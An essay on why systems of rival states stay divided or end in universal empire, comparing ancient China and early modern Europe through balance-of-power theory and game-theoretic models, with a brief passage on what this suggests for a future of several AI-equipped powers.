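# How long divided state systems last, and what history suggests about a world of several AI-equipped powers

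## What it means for a system of states to last

A state system is a group of states close enough that each has to take the others' actions into account. Some systems have stayed divided for many centuries, while others have ended with a single state ruling nearly everyone in them. Ancient China is the standard example of the second outcome. Its states fought, allied and sent each other envoys for several hundred years, much as European states later did, until the western kingdom of Qin completed its conquest of its last six rivals in 221 BC. Rome brought the Mediterranean under its rule in a similar way, but more slowly, between the third and first centuries BC. After Roman power in the west broke up in the fifth century AD, Europe never had a single ruler again.

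*From the 'Great Convergence' to the 'First Great Divergence'*, by the historian Walter Scheidel (2007), compares how long China and the Roman world were united. Two thousand years ago, Rome and the Han dynasty, which took over China soon after Qin's conquest, together ruled perhaps half of humanity, each with a territory of about four million square kilometres. The land that Qin held at its greatest extent, in 214 BC, had one government for 936 of the next 2,220 years, or 42 percent of the time. The land that Rome held when the emperor Augustus died in AD 14 was united for about 350 years, and not at all in the last sixteen centuries. Scheidel's later book, *Escape from Rome*, reports that Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's population and that no European power since has ruled more than about 20 percent.

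The Chinese figure is less than half. Qin ended the old system, but China broke up repeatedly afterwards and spent most of its later history without one government over that whole area. In *A Dynamic Theory of World Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui (2010) remarks that specialists on Europe take checks and balances for granted while specialists on China take universal empire for granted, although the two systems closely resembled each other when they were divided. The name *Zhongguo*, now usually translated as "Middle Kingdom", originally meant "central states".

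### Systems, poles and hegemons

How long a system lasted depends partly on how its beginning is defined. On one definition, neighbours do not form a system while their quarrels stay local. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) therefore starts the Chinese system in 656 BC, when the eastern state of Qi formed a northern alliance to help the small state of Zheng against Chu, the great power of the south. No earlier war had drawn in most of the major states. By the same reasoning, the European system starts in 1495, when other powers responded to a French invasion of Italy with a treaty at Venice. David Wilkinson's *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850* (1999) treats the Chinese states as independent from 771 BC, when an alliance of nomads captured the capital of the Zhou dynasty, until then their overlord, and killed its king. The Chinese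 system therefore lasted 435 years by Hui's dating and about 550 by Wilkinson's.

Europe's closing date is odder, because Hui stops in 1815, with Napoleon's defeat, even though Europe stayed divided. The 320 years from 1495 are therefore only the minimum length of that division.

A system's polarity is the number of great powers in it. A system with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, with three tripolar and with more than three multipolar. Wilkinson, who classifies East Asia at 25-year intervals over nearly three thousand years, adds a nonpolar class for times when there are many small states and no great power. Hegemony and universal empire are at the other end of the range. Under hegemony, one state controls the foreign policy of others, which keep their own governments. In a universal empire, one state rules all or nearly all of the system. Unipolarity falls short of both, since a lone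 great power might control no other state.

Scholars disagree about how many poles the system has even today. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of tripolar systems, lists three: China, Russia and the United States. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* puts more weight on the ability to send forces anywhere in the world, in which the United States has no equal, and concludes that the system is still unipolar. Since specialists studying present-day armies arrive at both one and three, an estimate of polarity in 550 BC based on court chronicles should carry a wide margin of error.

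Balancing means acting to stop a potential hegemon. States can form alliances (external balancing) or build up their own strength (internal balancing), which often involves emulation, the copying of the leading state's weapons, institutions or methods. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) uses the term strictly. A state that allies with the strongest power to beat a local enemy may see itself as balancing against that enemy, but across the system as a whole it is bandwagoning, or joining the strongest side. A state may also pass the buck, leaving others to resist the potential hegemon.

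The phrase "balance of power" is more confusing than useful here, because writers use it both for an even spread of strength and for balancing, the behaviour that should produce it. A 1953 survey by the political scientist Ernst Haas found eight meanings. The distinction matters because states can do a good deal of balancing and still end up under one ruler, as the Chinese states did.

### Watson's scale

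Hegemony has no sharp boundary with either independence or empire. Adam Watson, a former diplomat who became a scholar of international relations, came to doubt that anyone could sort systems of states and empires into separate categories. In *The Evolution of International Society* (1992), he placed them all on one spectrum, from absolute independence to absolute empire, and held that no real system sits at either end.

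Watson divides the spectrum into independence, hegemony, dominion and empire. Independent states have the final say over their external and domestic decisions, though treaties and pressure from neighbours limit their choices. Under hegemony, a power sets the rules for relations between states but leaves their domestic affairs alone. Under dominion, it also intervenes in their internal government, but they remain separate states with some control over their own affairs. Watson's examples are eastern Europe under the Soviet Union, Herod's kingdom under Augustus and the Indian princes under the British. Empire is direct administration from a centre. Suzerainty, a term historians use for China's position over Korea and Vietnam, is vaguer. It can mean real political control or an overlordship with very little power.

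Watson compares the four categories to the colours of a rainbow, which are convenient divisions of a continuous range of wavelengths. A single system can include several categories at once. An empire that governs its core directly may have a ring of dominion around it, then a ring of hegemony, and beyond that states outside its influence.

Systems also move along the scale. Watson attributes this to rulers wanting both order, which brings peace and prosperity but limits their freedom of action, and independence, which gives them that freedom but leaves them militarily and economically insecure. He asks whether this conflict makes systems behave like a pendulum, with its lowest point somewhere between hegemony and dominion. (*Beyond the pendulum*, a later study of his work, points out that he mostly writes of a spectrum, the arc through which the pendulum swings.) If systems do tend to drift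 towards that middle region, a long period of real independence needs as much explaining as an empire does.

Watson's definition of hegemony is too broad for judging whether a system stayed divided, because it includes joint leadership. It covers Athens and Sparta after the Persian wars, and the five great powers that managed Europe after 1815. A system led jointly is still divided, since any of the leading powers can leave the arrangement or go to war with the others. A system should count as unified under a hegemon only if one state controls it.

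Domination also has to cover enough of the system. Kaufman and colleagues require only that one state dominate most of it militarily and politically. Requiring domination of the whole system would leave almost no cases, since even Rome had the Parthian Empire to its east, German tribes to its north and Picts beyond its frontier in Britain.

The date a state system ended can depend heavily on whether hegemony counts as the end or only annexation does. In 310 BC, by Wilkinson's account, every major Chinese state except Yan in the northeast submitted to Qin. If hegemony is enough, the system ended then. But Qin lost its hegemony in a succession crisis between 307 and 305 BC, two of the states that had submitted went over to Qi, and the wars continued for more than eighty years before Qin annexed all the other states. Annexation is harder to reverse than hegemony, which can lapse quickly because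 the subordinate governments still have their own courts and armies. Rebels overthrew the Qin dynasty within about fifteen years of its final conquest, but the fighting produced another empire, the Han.

### Three things that can last

Calling a state system long-lived can mean that it stayed divided, with no state ever controlling or ruling nearly all the others. It can also mean that a particular distribution of power held, such as the same two great powers facing each other for decades, or that the individual states survived.

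China stayed divided for more than five centuries, although the distribution of power among its states seldom stayed the same for long. Between 650 and 625 BC alone, by Wilkinson's account, the system went from two great powers to several, then to one, then back to two, and then to several again. Some of these changes depended on how long a ruler lived. Qi lost its leading position after its Duke Huan died in 643 BC, and the dominance of Jin, another northern state, faded after Duke Wen died in 628 BC.

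The states themselves fared worse. About 170 of them existed in 722 BC and 22 were left by 463 BC. These figures come from two different historians and do not quite fit. The historian who finds 22 survivors counts "110 or more" states destroyed, so the starting number could have been as low as 132. On either count, at least five in every six states had gone by 463 BC, nearly two and a half centuries before the division ended. Zheng, the state whose defence opened the system on Hui's dating, survived until its neighbour Han (a kingdom, unrelated to the later dynasty) annexed it in stages between 398 and 375 BC. Jin disappeared by splitting into three states from 453 BC, which increased the number of members.

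Writers on international relations often use "stability" for all of this, and sometimes for the absence of major war as well. The Chinese record is a good reason to keep these meanings separate. By Hui's figures, there were 256 wars involving at least one great power between 656 and 221 BC, more than one every two years, yet the system stayed divided throughout. The system's survival was little help to the rulers of states that were lost, such as Zheng, but the loss of Zheng matters little to a theory about whether one state ends up dominating the rest.

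Advances in artificial intelligence have given people a new reason to ask whether divided state systems can last. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on what might make the long-run future go well, considers the possibility that only a minority of people, perhaps as few as one in a million, will both arrive at the right moral view and want to act on it. Such a minority might still get most of what it wants through value trade (also called moral trade), in which groups with different moral aims give up what they value less for what they value more. For example, one group might build a fairly conventional utopia in the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to a group with larger and stranger plans. The minority would need something to bargain with, however, and if a handful of people hold all the power, there may well be no one among them who holds the right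 view. Power could stay spread out if several states had advanced AI and none could subdue the others, but this would not be enough on its own, because the rulers of a dozen independent states could all want much the same thing.

### The cases in order

The historical evidence covers about three thousand years. Kaufman and colleagues supply the dates for Assyria, India, the Greeks and Persia, the Americas and later East Asia. Several of the dates below are simply where a scholar chose to start or stop looking, so they don't mark the end of anything. Wilkinson's East Asian record, from 1025 BC to AD 1850, spans several rows.

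| Dates | System | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| c. 900–600 BC | Assyria and the ancient Middle East | Assyria came to dominate the region and then fell |
| 771 or 656 to 221 BC | Ancient China | Qin created a universal empire |
| c. 600–232 BC | Ancient India | The Mauryan empire absorbed most of the kingdoms and republics |
| 5th century BC | Greek city-states and Persia | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
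| 3rd–1st centuries BC | The Mediterranean | Rome gained hegemony first and direct rule later |
| 5th century AD onwards | Europe after Rome | No state has ruled more than a fraction of it for long |
| 1300–1900 | East Asia around China | China held the highest rank, while Korea, Vietnam and Japan mostly kept their own governments |
| 1400–1800 | The Americas | Regional empires rose, and Europeans then conquered them |
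| 1495–1815 | Early modern Europe | Every bid for mastery failed, Napoleon's included |
| 1945 onwards | The world | Two superpowers faced each other until 1991; scholars dispute the number of poles since |

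## What theory predicts about balance and domination

The best-known theory about state systems predicts that they stay divided. Versions of it are centuries old, but the political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave it its standard modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He meant it to cover any system of independent states, and he later cited China's Warring States, the last phase of the ancient Chinese system, as an example of the same patterns. As Hui points out, the example is awkward because that system ended under one ruler.

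### Why states should balance

Waltz starts from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above the states. A state can't count on anyone to enforce a treaty or rescue it from an invader, so it has to provide for its own safety. He also assumes that states want at least to survive. Some may want far more, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If one state becomes strong enough to overpower the others, their survival depends on its goodwill, which may not last. They therefore have a reason to arm, or to ally with each other, until it can no longer overpower them. Fear of the strongest state is enough to motivate this, even if none of them wants power to be spread evenly.

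The same reasoning applies to a state choosing between two coalitions. According to adambrown.info's notes on *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz expects it to join the weaker one, because states value power as a means, not an end. Helping the stronger coalition win could leave a state alone with a partner it can't resist. Waltz's examples of balancing include the 1894 alliance between republican France and autocratic Russia.

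How states balance depends on the number of great powers. Waltz wrote in a later article that when there are more than two, they rely on allies as well as on their own efforts. With only two, neither has a third great power to turn to, so they balance mostly by arming themselves.

Jack Levy, a political scientist who has reviewed this literature several times, states the prediction more exactly, in wording that Kaufman and colleagues adopt: hegemonies don't form in systems of several states because the other leading states perceive the threat and balance against it. An ambitious state may expect a blocking coalition and hold back, or it may go ahead and lose to one. Levy thinks this mechanism almost always works.

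Waltz sets only two conditions, anarchy and the wish to survive, and they aren't quite enough to support Levy's prediction. The other states must also be stronger together than the would-be hegemon, or their resistance comes too late. They must recognise the danger while they still have that advantage. They must fear the would-be hegemon more than they fear each other. And some of them must take on the burden of resisting, even if they could leave it to others. Most objections to the theory are that one of these conditions often fails.

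### The costs and returns of conquest

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) argues that a state keeps expanding as long as another conquest brings in more than it costs. In his account, each further conquest eventually costs more and brings in less, and a state that keeps expanding after the costs exceed the returns ruins itself.

Distance is the most important obstacle to conquest. An army far from home has to carry or buy its food, and orders and reinforcements reach it late. A state's usable power therefore falls as it operates farther from its base, and the economist Kenneth Boulding called the rate of this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. Conquered people also resist, and governing them can cost more than they pay in taxes.

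Scholars have put Gilpin on both sides of this debate. Hui treats the rising costs he describes as a second limit on domination, alongside balancing. Kaufman and colleagues list him among the theorists who expect hegemony to be the usual condition of state systems. Both readings seem fair. Rising costs limit how far any state can expand, but the argument doesn't show that this limit falls short of the whole system. Where distances are short, the land is rich and the new subjects are easy to tax, a state could take over the whole system before rising costs stopped it.

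Conquest can also pay for more conquest. Hui quotes the economist Carl Kaysen, who observed that a successful war often brought the winner land and the people who worked it, adding directly to its economic and political power. Suppose that ten states have 30 units of strength each, and that one of them attacks the others singly while the rest look on. If it can use everything it takes, then after five conquests it is stronger than all the survivors combined. If fighting and resistance destroy half the value of each conquest, it needs six, and if they destroy three-quarters, it needs seven. The yield matters less than one might expect, because every conquest also removes a possible member of the coalition against it. (If a conquest adds nothing at all, the conqueror never gets ahead of the survivors until it has beaten every one of them.)

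### Why the others might look on

All of this depends on the other states standing by. They might do so because each would benefit from successful resistance whether or not it took part, which makes balancing a collective-action problem.

Suppose five states face a would-be hegemon. Each values its independence at 60 units and would lose 10 units by joining the resistance. Each state that joins raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. Joining therefore improves a state's own prospects by 6 units, less than the 10 it would lose, so it stays out. Yet if all five joined, each would gain 30 units and lose only 10. States in this position have an incentive to pass the buck, leaving others to resist. Hui lists other ways of not resisting, including declaring neutrality, keeping away from the likely victims, appeasing the would-be hegemon and submitting outright.

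The problem shrinks when a state knows that its own contribution will decide the outcome, which is more likely with three states than with thirty. Distrust between allies may also help. Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* models enemies who ally against a common threat. Their rivalry leads them to commit more resources to the fight in advance and to free ride less, which improves their chances of winning. When the alliance is unstable, the weaker members commit a larger proportion of their resources than the stronger ones. This is the opposite of the economist Mancur Olson's classic result, in which the large members contribute more than their share.

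In Waltz's theory, states seek safety, but some states seek territory or spoils and would rather join the winning side than stop the leader. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) contrasts a world where states tend to bandwagon, or join the stronger side, with one where they tend to balance against it. If states tend to bandwagon, a small local upset can grow as its effects spread. Dean Acheson, then a senior US State Department official, was thinking of such a world in 1947 when he warned the cabinet about what would follow if Greece fell. If states tend to balance, the world has many separate regional balances that correct themselves, so a prudent power can limit its commitments to places where its core interests are at stake.

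A state that bandwagons with the leader makes the leader's next step easier and gives the remaining states a better reason to do the same, whereas a state that balances against it makes that step harder.

States also have difficulty knowing whom to balance against. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a book about how states respond to potential threats such as a rising China, examines how the rising state's actions, the balance of forces and the value of delay affect that response. Waiting is attractive because the rising state may turn out to have modest aims or may run into trouble on its own. If neither happens, the states that waited will face a stronger opponent.

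Arming early as a precaution is also risky. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models states that are unsure whether others want their territory. A state that arms to deter them has less left to enjoy in peacetime, so it values the status quo less. That makes it more of a threat to its neighbours, who arm in turn.

### Three states and 300 units

Verbal arguments can't settle whether the incentive to balance outweighs these reasons not to, because each side can always add another consideration. In the 1980s several political scientists turned to game theory instead. In the chapter *System stability and the balance of power*, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) set out conditions under which a system of states survives with no one to enforce agreements.

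In their book, Niou and colleagues distinguish two meanings of stability. System stability exists when no state faces the possible loss of its sovereignty. Resource stability exists when the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies do better than others. System stability is a demanding standard because it requires every state to survive, not just the system to remain divided.

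In the basic model, each state has a quantity of resources, which it tries to increase and which also determines its strength in war. Any state or coalition with more than half of all resources can eliminate the other states and take what they have. War uses up no resources, distance doesn't matter, and coalition partners can attack each other as soon as they have won.

Take three states, A with 120 units, B with 100 and C with 80. The total is 300, so it takes more than 150 to win. No state has that much alone, but any two do together.

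Suppose A and B agree to destroy C and divide its 80 units. B can't let A take more than 30, because with more than 150 units A could destroy B next. For the same reason, A can't let B take more than 50. Since 30 and 50 add up to 80, the only division safe for both gives A 30 and B 50, which leaves each with 150.

C can do better than wait for this by offering A 30 units at once, which leaves A with 150, B with 100 and C with 50. A then has everything it could have gained safely from the war without having to fight, so it will accept if fighting carries any risk or loss. B has too little to eliminate anyone alone. C has lost three-eighths of its resources but survives.

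The new distribution also holds, at least while the numbers stay the same. A has exactly half the total and would need more than half to destroy B and C. They have the other half between them, so they can't destroy A. A could propose a joint attack on B or C, but if A took any of the spoils, it would pass 150 and could then destroy its partner. No partner would agree to that, and A has no reason to attack if it gains nothing.

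C could have bought off B instead, but raising B to 150 would cost it 50 units. Each of the three states has a cheapest way out if the other two threaten it:

| State under threat | Cheapest payment | Holdings afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 to B | 70, 150, 80 |
| B | 30 to A | 150, 70, 80 |
| C | 30 to A | 150, 100, 50 |

A, the strongest state, has the most to lose as a target and is the natural recipient of resources when another state is the target, so it has good reason to threaten one of the others before they combine against it. All three states survive in every case, so the example has system stability. But the distribution of 120, 100 and 80 is not resource stable, because a threat alone can move 30 or 50 units from one state to another.

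Suppose instead that the holdings are 160, 80 and 60, so that A has more than half of the same total of 300. Even if B and C form a perfect alliance, with no buck-passing and no doubt about who the threat is, they have only 140. A can eliminate them both, and neither can offer A anything it couldn't take. A can therefore unify the system even if B and C balance against it in the final crisis. If anyone made a mistake, it was earlier, when A was still below 150.

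Geography can protect B and C. Suppose that A loses 5 units of usable strength for every 100 kilometres its army travels, while B and C fight at home at full strength. At 400 kilometres A is down to 140 units and no longer has the advantage, so B and C are safe beyond that distance. This decline in strength with distance is called the loss-of-strength gradient, so A's lead of 20 units matters much more on a plain than across a sea. Niou and colleagues add geography to their theory later in the book, along with the costs of war, economic growth and preventive war.

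Giving resources to a threatening state is safe only if that state won't then outgrow the others. With holdings of 120, 100 and 80, A would have to grow by more than half, while B and C stood still, before it could overpower them together. Once C has given it 30 units, A has 150 against their combined 150, and can overpower them if it grows even slightly faster than they do. If B and C expect A to grow faster, they should attack while they still have 180 units to its 120, and C should not give A anything.

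A system can stay divided while a state too small to be needed as an ally is eliminated. Suppose four states have 100, 90, 80 and 30 units, again 300 in total. Any two of the larger three can win without the smallest, so none of them needs it as an ally. It also can't protect itself by giving up resources as C did, because raising the largest state to 150 would take 50 units and it has only 30. If the two largest attack it, even the third state's help gives it just 110 units against 190. The attackers can split its resources equally and end up with 115 and 105, leaving three states, none of them near half the total. Something similar happened to most of the small states of ancient China.

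Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, reworked balance-of-power theory as a game in which every move is explicit and nothing outside the game enforces agreements. Their main conclusion is that there is at least one world in which the balance of power guarantees every state's sovereignty. They compare that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. The result shows that, in theory, anarchy does not have to end in conquest, but it gives no reason to think that real systems resemble the model.

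### Changing the rules

Small changes in a game's rules alter which states survive and how many resources they keep. In an earlier game from Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986), a victim can't hand over resources before two allies attack, but it can choose which of them to fight. The unopposed attacker is then free to take the victim's resources, which makes it a threat to its ally. Once it has close to half of all resources, the opposed attacker does better to stop fighting the victim and turn against its ally. How much the victim keeps depends on how quickly the unopposed attacker can absorb what it takes and how long the others need to redirect their forces.

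Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out to Wagner that paying in advance would leave the victim with more. Wagner agreed that it would, but only if the other attacker can't respond in time. In the three-state example, B and C have 180 units between them until C's payment to A goes through. If B hears of the offer before then, it can propose that B and C attack A instead, which both would prefer to letting A profit. So whether the weakest state survives by buying off the strongest or by allying against it may depend on how fast and how secretly states can make deals.

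Wagner found that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable when one state's gain is always another's loss, and that in one well-defined sense three is the most stable number. This conflicts with much of the earlier literature. He also found that some distributions of power lead to peace as well as survival, and that the more stable of these are unequal.

Wagner's oddest result is that being able to make binding agreements may reduce stability. In the three-state example, C survives because A and B can't trust each other with more than 150 units. If A could bind itself never to attack B, the two could divide C however they liked, and C would have nothing to offer that they couldn't take. Wagner suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over dividing Germany may be a real case of victors unable to trust each other with the spoils.

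Powell's own model leaves out the third state to look more closely at bargaining. In Powell (1996), *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, two states share a territory. The first has a share q and the second the rest. They take turns proposing a new division, and a state that receives an offer can accept it, make a counter-offer or attack. In a war, the first state wins all the territory with probability p and otherwise loses all of it. If the whole territory is worth 1 and the first state's cost of fighting is c, war is worth p − c to it. If this is more than its current share is worth, the state is dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than keep the current division.

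When each state knows how willing the other is to fight, they never go to war, because the satisfied state can concede just enough to prevent it. War comes from uncertainty, because a satisfied state that doesn't know how willing its rival is to fight has to weigh the size of its concession against the risk of an attack.

Powell considers the case where both states are risk-neutral and each thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the dissatisfied first state is offered a share x between q and p, the probability of war is p − x. A satisfied state with high costs will offer a lot to avoid war, while one with low costs may offer nothing. Averaged over the satisfied state's possible costs, the probability of war is d − d², where d is the gap between p and q. This rises to one quarter when the gap is a half and stays there for any larger gap.

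War is least likely when each state's share of territory matches its share of power, whether or not the shares are equal. If two equally strong states each have half the territory, the gap between power and territory is zero and so is the chance of war. If they are equally strong but one has only a third of the territory, the gap is one sixth and the chance of war is about 14 percent. If one state has two-thirds of both the power and the territory, the chance is zero again.

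This contradicts two older schools of thought, one that expects peace when power is even and one that expects it when one side is far stronger. It fits better with Gilpin, who traced the great wars between leading states to a mismatch between the distribution of power and the settlement left over from the previous great war. Powell also thinks it may explain why statistical studies of power and war had reached conflicting answers, since they generally hadn't controlled for the existing division.

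In the model, war ends with one side owning everything in dispute. If the dispute covers everything the two states have, any war unifies them, and a large lead in power does not threaten the division as long as the leader has an equally large lead in holdings. The danger is much greater when the leader's lead in power has grown larger than its lead in holdings.

Powell acknowledges that his model leaves out coalitions, since it has only two states, and that it holds p constant. A concession therefore satisfies a rival without making it stronger. In the three-state model, the 30 units that C gives up also add 30 units to A's military strength. As I would expect, the two models disagree about appeasement. Which one fits a particular case depends largely on whether the rival can use what it gains to take more.

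### Where the predictions differ

Both sides can explain a system that stays divided and, with a little more difficulty, one that ends in empire. They make different predictions about how a system reaches either outcome.

*Testing theories of alliance formation*, a study of Southwest Asia, describes two opposing predictions about alliances. Waltz predicts that states will ally against the strongest power, so the coalition against it should grow as it approaches half of the system's strength. The bandwagoning view predicts that states will start defecting to the leader at that point. The study also warns that predictions based on strength alone leave out other important influences on alliances. For example, a state may fear a weak neighbour more than a strong power far away.

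Motin (2024) expects that in a system of three great powers, the two weaker ones will usually ally against the strongest. If one of the three suddenly declines, he expects the other two to race to seize what they can from it. A theory of pure balancing does not easily explain that race, because at least one of the two should prefer a weak third power to a stronger rival.

Where an expanding state stops can help show why it stopped. If balancing limits expansion, the state should stop when it meets a coalition or a rival that has armed against it. If Gilpin's costs limit expansion, it should stop at deserts, seas, poor land or rebellious provinces, even when no coalition opposes it. Location doesn't always distinguish the two explanations, because a coalition is itself a cost, but a conqueror that stops with no serious opponent in front of it is evidence for Gilpin's.

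Balancing theory also implies that a big conquest makes the next one harder, because the survivors take fright and combine. If conquest is cumulative, the next one gets easier, because the conqueror has grown and the survivors have lost heart or allies. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the first view implies that state systems normally have two or more great powers over the long run, while the second implies that hegemony is normal.

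Balance-of-power theory is hard to test for two reasons. First, Waltz held that a balance, once upset, will return in one way or another, but he gave no deadline, and according to adambrown.info, he conceded that the theory's predictions are indeterminate. A hegemony that has lasted fifty years might refute him, or it might still end. Second, in Levy's version the prospect of a coalition can deter ambitious states, so a century in which no state tried to dominate counts as a success for balancing, though it could equally be a century in which conquest offered too little gain. A fair test has to include the times when a state was strong enough to try to dominate and didn't, and it has to set in advance how long the other states have to respond.

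## A paired case study of ancient China and early modern Europe

Balancing worked in ancient China for about three centuries and then failed, whereas in Europe no state's bid for mastery succeeded. Hui set out a single explanation for both histories in her 2004 article and expanded it in a book, *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005).

She compares China between 656 and 221 BC with Europe between 1495 and 1815, two systems at opposite ends of Eurasia and more than 2,000 years apart. The textbook method is to compare two cases that differ in only one respect. She admits that hers don't qualify, but argues that anyone who followed that rule strictly could compare little besides neighbouring countries. Her method comes from the social scientists Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly, who pair unlike cases, look for the same causal mechanisms in both,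 and ask which local conditions made the results differ. China and Europe suit this method because in both, feudal ties broke down, rulers fought constantly and came to claim sole authority within their borders, and states allied against the strongest.

Hui also uses the Chinese case to ask why no European state conquered all its rivals as Qin did. Much of her answer concerns how European rulers paid for their armies. She avoids asking what went wrong with checks and balances in China, since that would assume that Europe's outcome is the normal one.

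### Two competing logics

Hui's "logic of balancing" consists of two obstacles to a would-be conqueror, balancing by other states and the rising costs of expansion. Her main addition to the theory is the "logic of domination", the ways an ambitious ruler can try to overcome them. He can divide his opponents by diplomacy and fight them one at a time. He can use deceit, bribery and massacre, which she calls Machiavellian tactics, although the Chinese military classic *Sunzi* recommended deception long before Machiavelli did. He can also reform his own state.

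Reform matters most in her account. War forces rulers to find more soldiers, more money and better officials. They can get them by building up the state's own administration, which she calls self-strengthening reform, or by relying on middlemen, which she calls a self-weakening expedient.

| What the ruler needs | Self-strengthening reform | Self-weakening expedient |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | National conscription | Mercenaries supplied by military contractors |
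| Money | Direct and indirect taxes, and measures to raise production | Private tax collectors and loans |
| Able officials | Appointment by merit instead of birth | Sale of offices |

A state can field an army by either method, and sooner with the expedients. But the middlemen keep part of the revenue and much of the control, and the debts outlast the campaign.

Waltz would call most of this internal balancing, and he assumed that states arm themselves to resist domination. But a state that taxes and conscripts efficiently can use the same capacity to attack. It can supply an army far from home and then tax and recruit the people it conquers, which reduces the costs that Gilpin thought would stop its expansion. It also needs fewer allies, so it shares less of the spoils and is less vulnerable if an ally deserts.

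Hui warns against treating this as a formula for prediction, because the outcome depends on the moves each side makes. The caution is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because if opposing mechanisms compete and either may win, almost any result fits.

### Three centuries of failed bids

Chu pushed north into the central plain in the seventh century BC until Qi's alliance of 656 stopped it. Qi soon declined through internal power struggles, and Jin replaced it as Chu's main opponent, stopping Chu's advance in 632. The two then fought for most of a century without either subduing the other, and made peace in 546. Wu, Chu's neighbour to the south-east, captured Chu's capital in 506, but Qin helped Chu drive Wu out. Yue, still farther to the south-east, conquered the overextended Wu in 473.

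Jin broke into Han, Wei and Zhao in 453 BC. Wei was the first of the three to seek dominance. It invaded Zhao in 354 and Han in 344, and both times Qi intervened and defeated it. Qi's own bid for dominance ended in 284, when an alliance of other states devastated it.

The five failures don't all support balancing theory. Other states stopped Chu, Wei and Qi much as Waltz would expect. Wu's collapse looks more like the overexpansion that Gilpin describes, and Jin broke up because its leading families fought each other. Even the most successful coalition, the one against Qi, didn't help preserve the system in the long run, because it removed the main rival of the state that later conquered the rest.

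### How Qin won

For most of this period, Qin was a second-rank power on the western edge of the system. Between 419 and 385 BC, it lost large tracts of land west of the Yellow River to Wei. Its rulers began their main reforms in 356, and Hui stresses that little in them was new. Much of the programme came from Wei. But Qin's version went further, and its rulers enforced it more consistently.

They removed the nobility from the administration and created a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that reached down to individual households. They gave land to every registered man and taxed nearly everything above subsistence. One historian estimates that the state took almost two-thirds of what a household produced. They introduced universal conscription, rewarded victory with land, honours and servants, and punished soldiers who deserted or surrendered with torture or death.

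Hui's counts of wars involving at least one great power show how much Qin's behaviour changed. From 656 to 357 BC, it started 11 of 161 such wars, or 7 percent. From 356 to 221, it started 51 of 95, or 54 percent, and it won 47 of those 51. Its neighbours responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three defeated Qin, though never decisively. A record of three successes in eight is poor, but it is much better than that of Qin's victims in general, who held off its attacks only four times in 51. (Some of the difference may be because states allied when they already thought they could win.)

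The states that might have joined more alliances against Qin were often fighting each other. Qin's six main rivals fought 27 of the 95 wars among themselves. The true number was higher, because Hui leaves out wars between states that had lost their great-power rank, as several of the six did. The strategist Zhang Yi told Qin's king not to worry much about a grand alliance, since "even blood brothers fight over money". Qin often attacked while its neighbours were busy with one another.

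Qin also reduced the difficulty of fighting far from home by taking nearby land first and using it as a base for the next campaign. When fighting looked too risky, it used deception. In 341 BC, its commander invited Wei's commander to peace talks, took him prisoner and then seized territory with little resistance. In 312, Qin was still weaker than either Qi or Chu, which were allied. Its king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon Qi. (A *li* is about half a kilometre, and historians disagree on whether the figure is a length or an area.) Chu broke the alliance, but Qin handed over only six *li*. Chu's king launched two hasty campaigns in revenge while Qi stayed out, and he lost 600 *li* of his own territory and two cities.

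For a long time, Qin's rivals had reason to be unsure whom to fear. Qi was the leading power from 341 BC, and by Hui's estimate Qin did not catch up with it until 288. Qin was clearly the greatest threat only after Qi's defeat in 284. By then, Han and Wei had lost their best troops in a battle against Qin in 293, and within five years Chu would lose the western half of its land.

Zhao was the exception, because it still had a strong army and a cavalry force created in 307. It had used them to conquer a smaller neighbour and expand northwards. In 279 Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could invade Chu without being attacked from behind, and Zhao agreed. Qin attacked Zhao in 262 but made no progress for two years. It then bribed officials at Zhao's court to have Zhao's commander dismissed, and won a crushing victory in 260.

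By 257 BC, Qin held about half the territory in the system. In the three-state model of Niou and colleagues, balancing fails once one state has more than half of all resources. But land is only a rough measure of resources, and the outcome in China was still open. In 247, an alliance under the sole command of a general from Wei defeated Qin and pushed it back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, the king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks that unification became more or less inevitable only after this, about 25 years before it happened.

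Qin began its final conquests in 236 BC. Han fell in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. Qin had made it difficult for these states to recover by taking their land and killing captured soldiers in large numbers. Emulation also made them easier to absorb, although it is supposed to protect states by keeping them level with the leader. They had copied one another's administrative reforms for two centuries, so each had a working system of officials and tax registers that Qin could take over.

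### Europe's bidders and their bills

Europe's first contest for mastery, between France and the Habsburgs, followed the French invasion of Italy in 1494. Under Charles V, the Habsburfamily held Spain, the Low Countries, Austria and much of Italy. To raise larger armies, both sides hired mercenaries through military contractors, borrowed from financiers and sold public offices.

Hui traces how these expedients reinforced one another. Contractors wanted their money every month, but ordinary revenue came in small amounts through the year. Rulers often couldn't pay, and then the troops mutinied or their contractors surrendered to the enemy. Lenders doubted that kings would repay them, so they demanded the right to collect and keep future taxes, sometimes for years ahead. A loan that paid for one campaign therefore left less money for the next. Men who had bought offices pocketed much of the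 money they handled, and the crown couldn't take an office back without compensating the owner.

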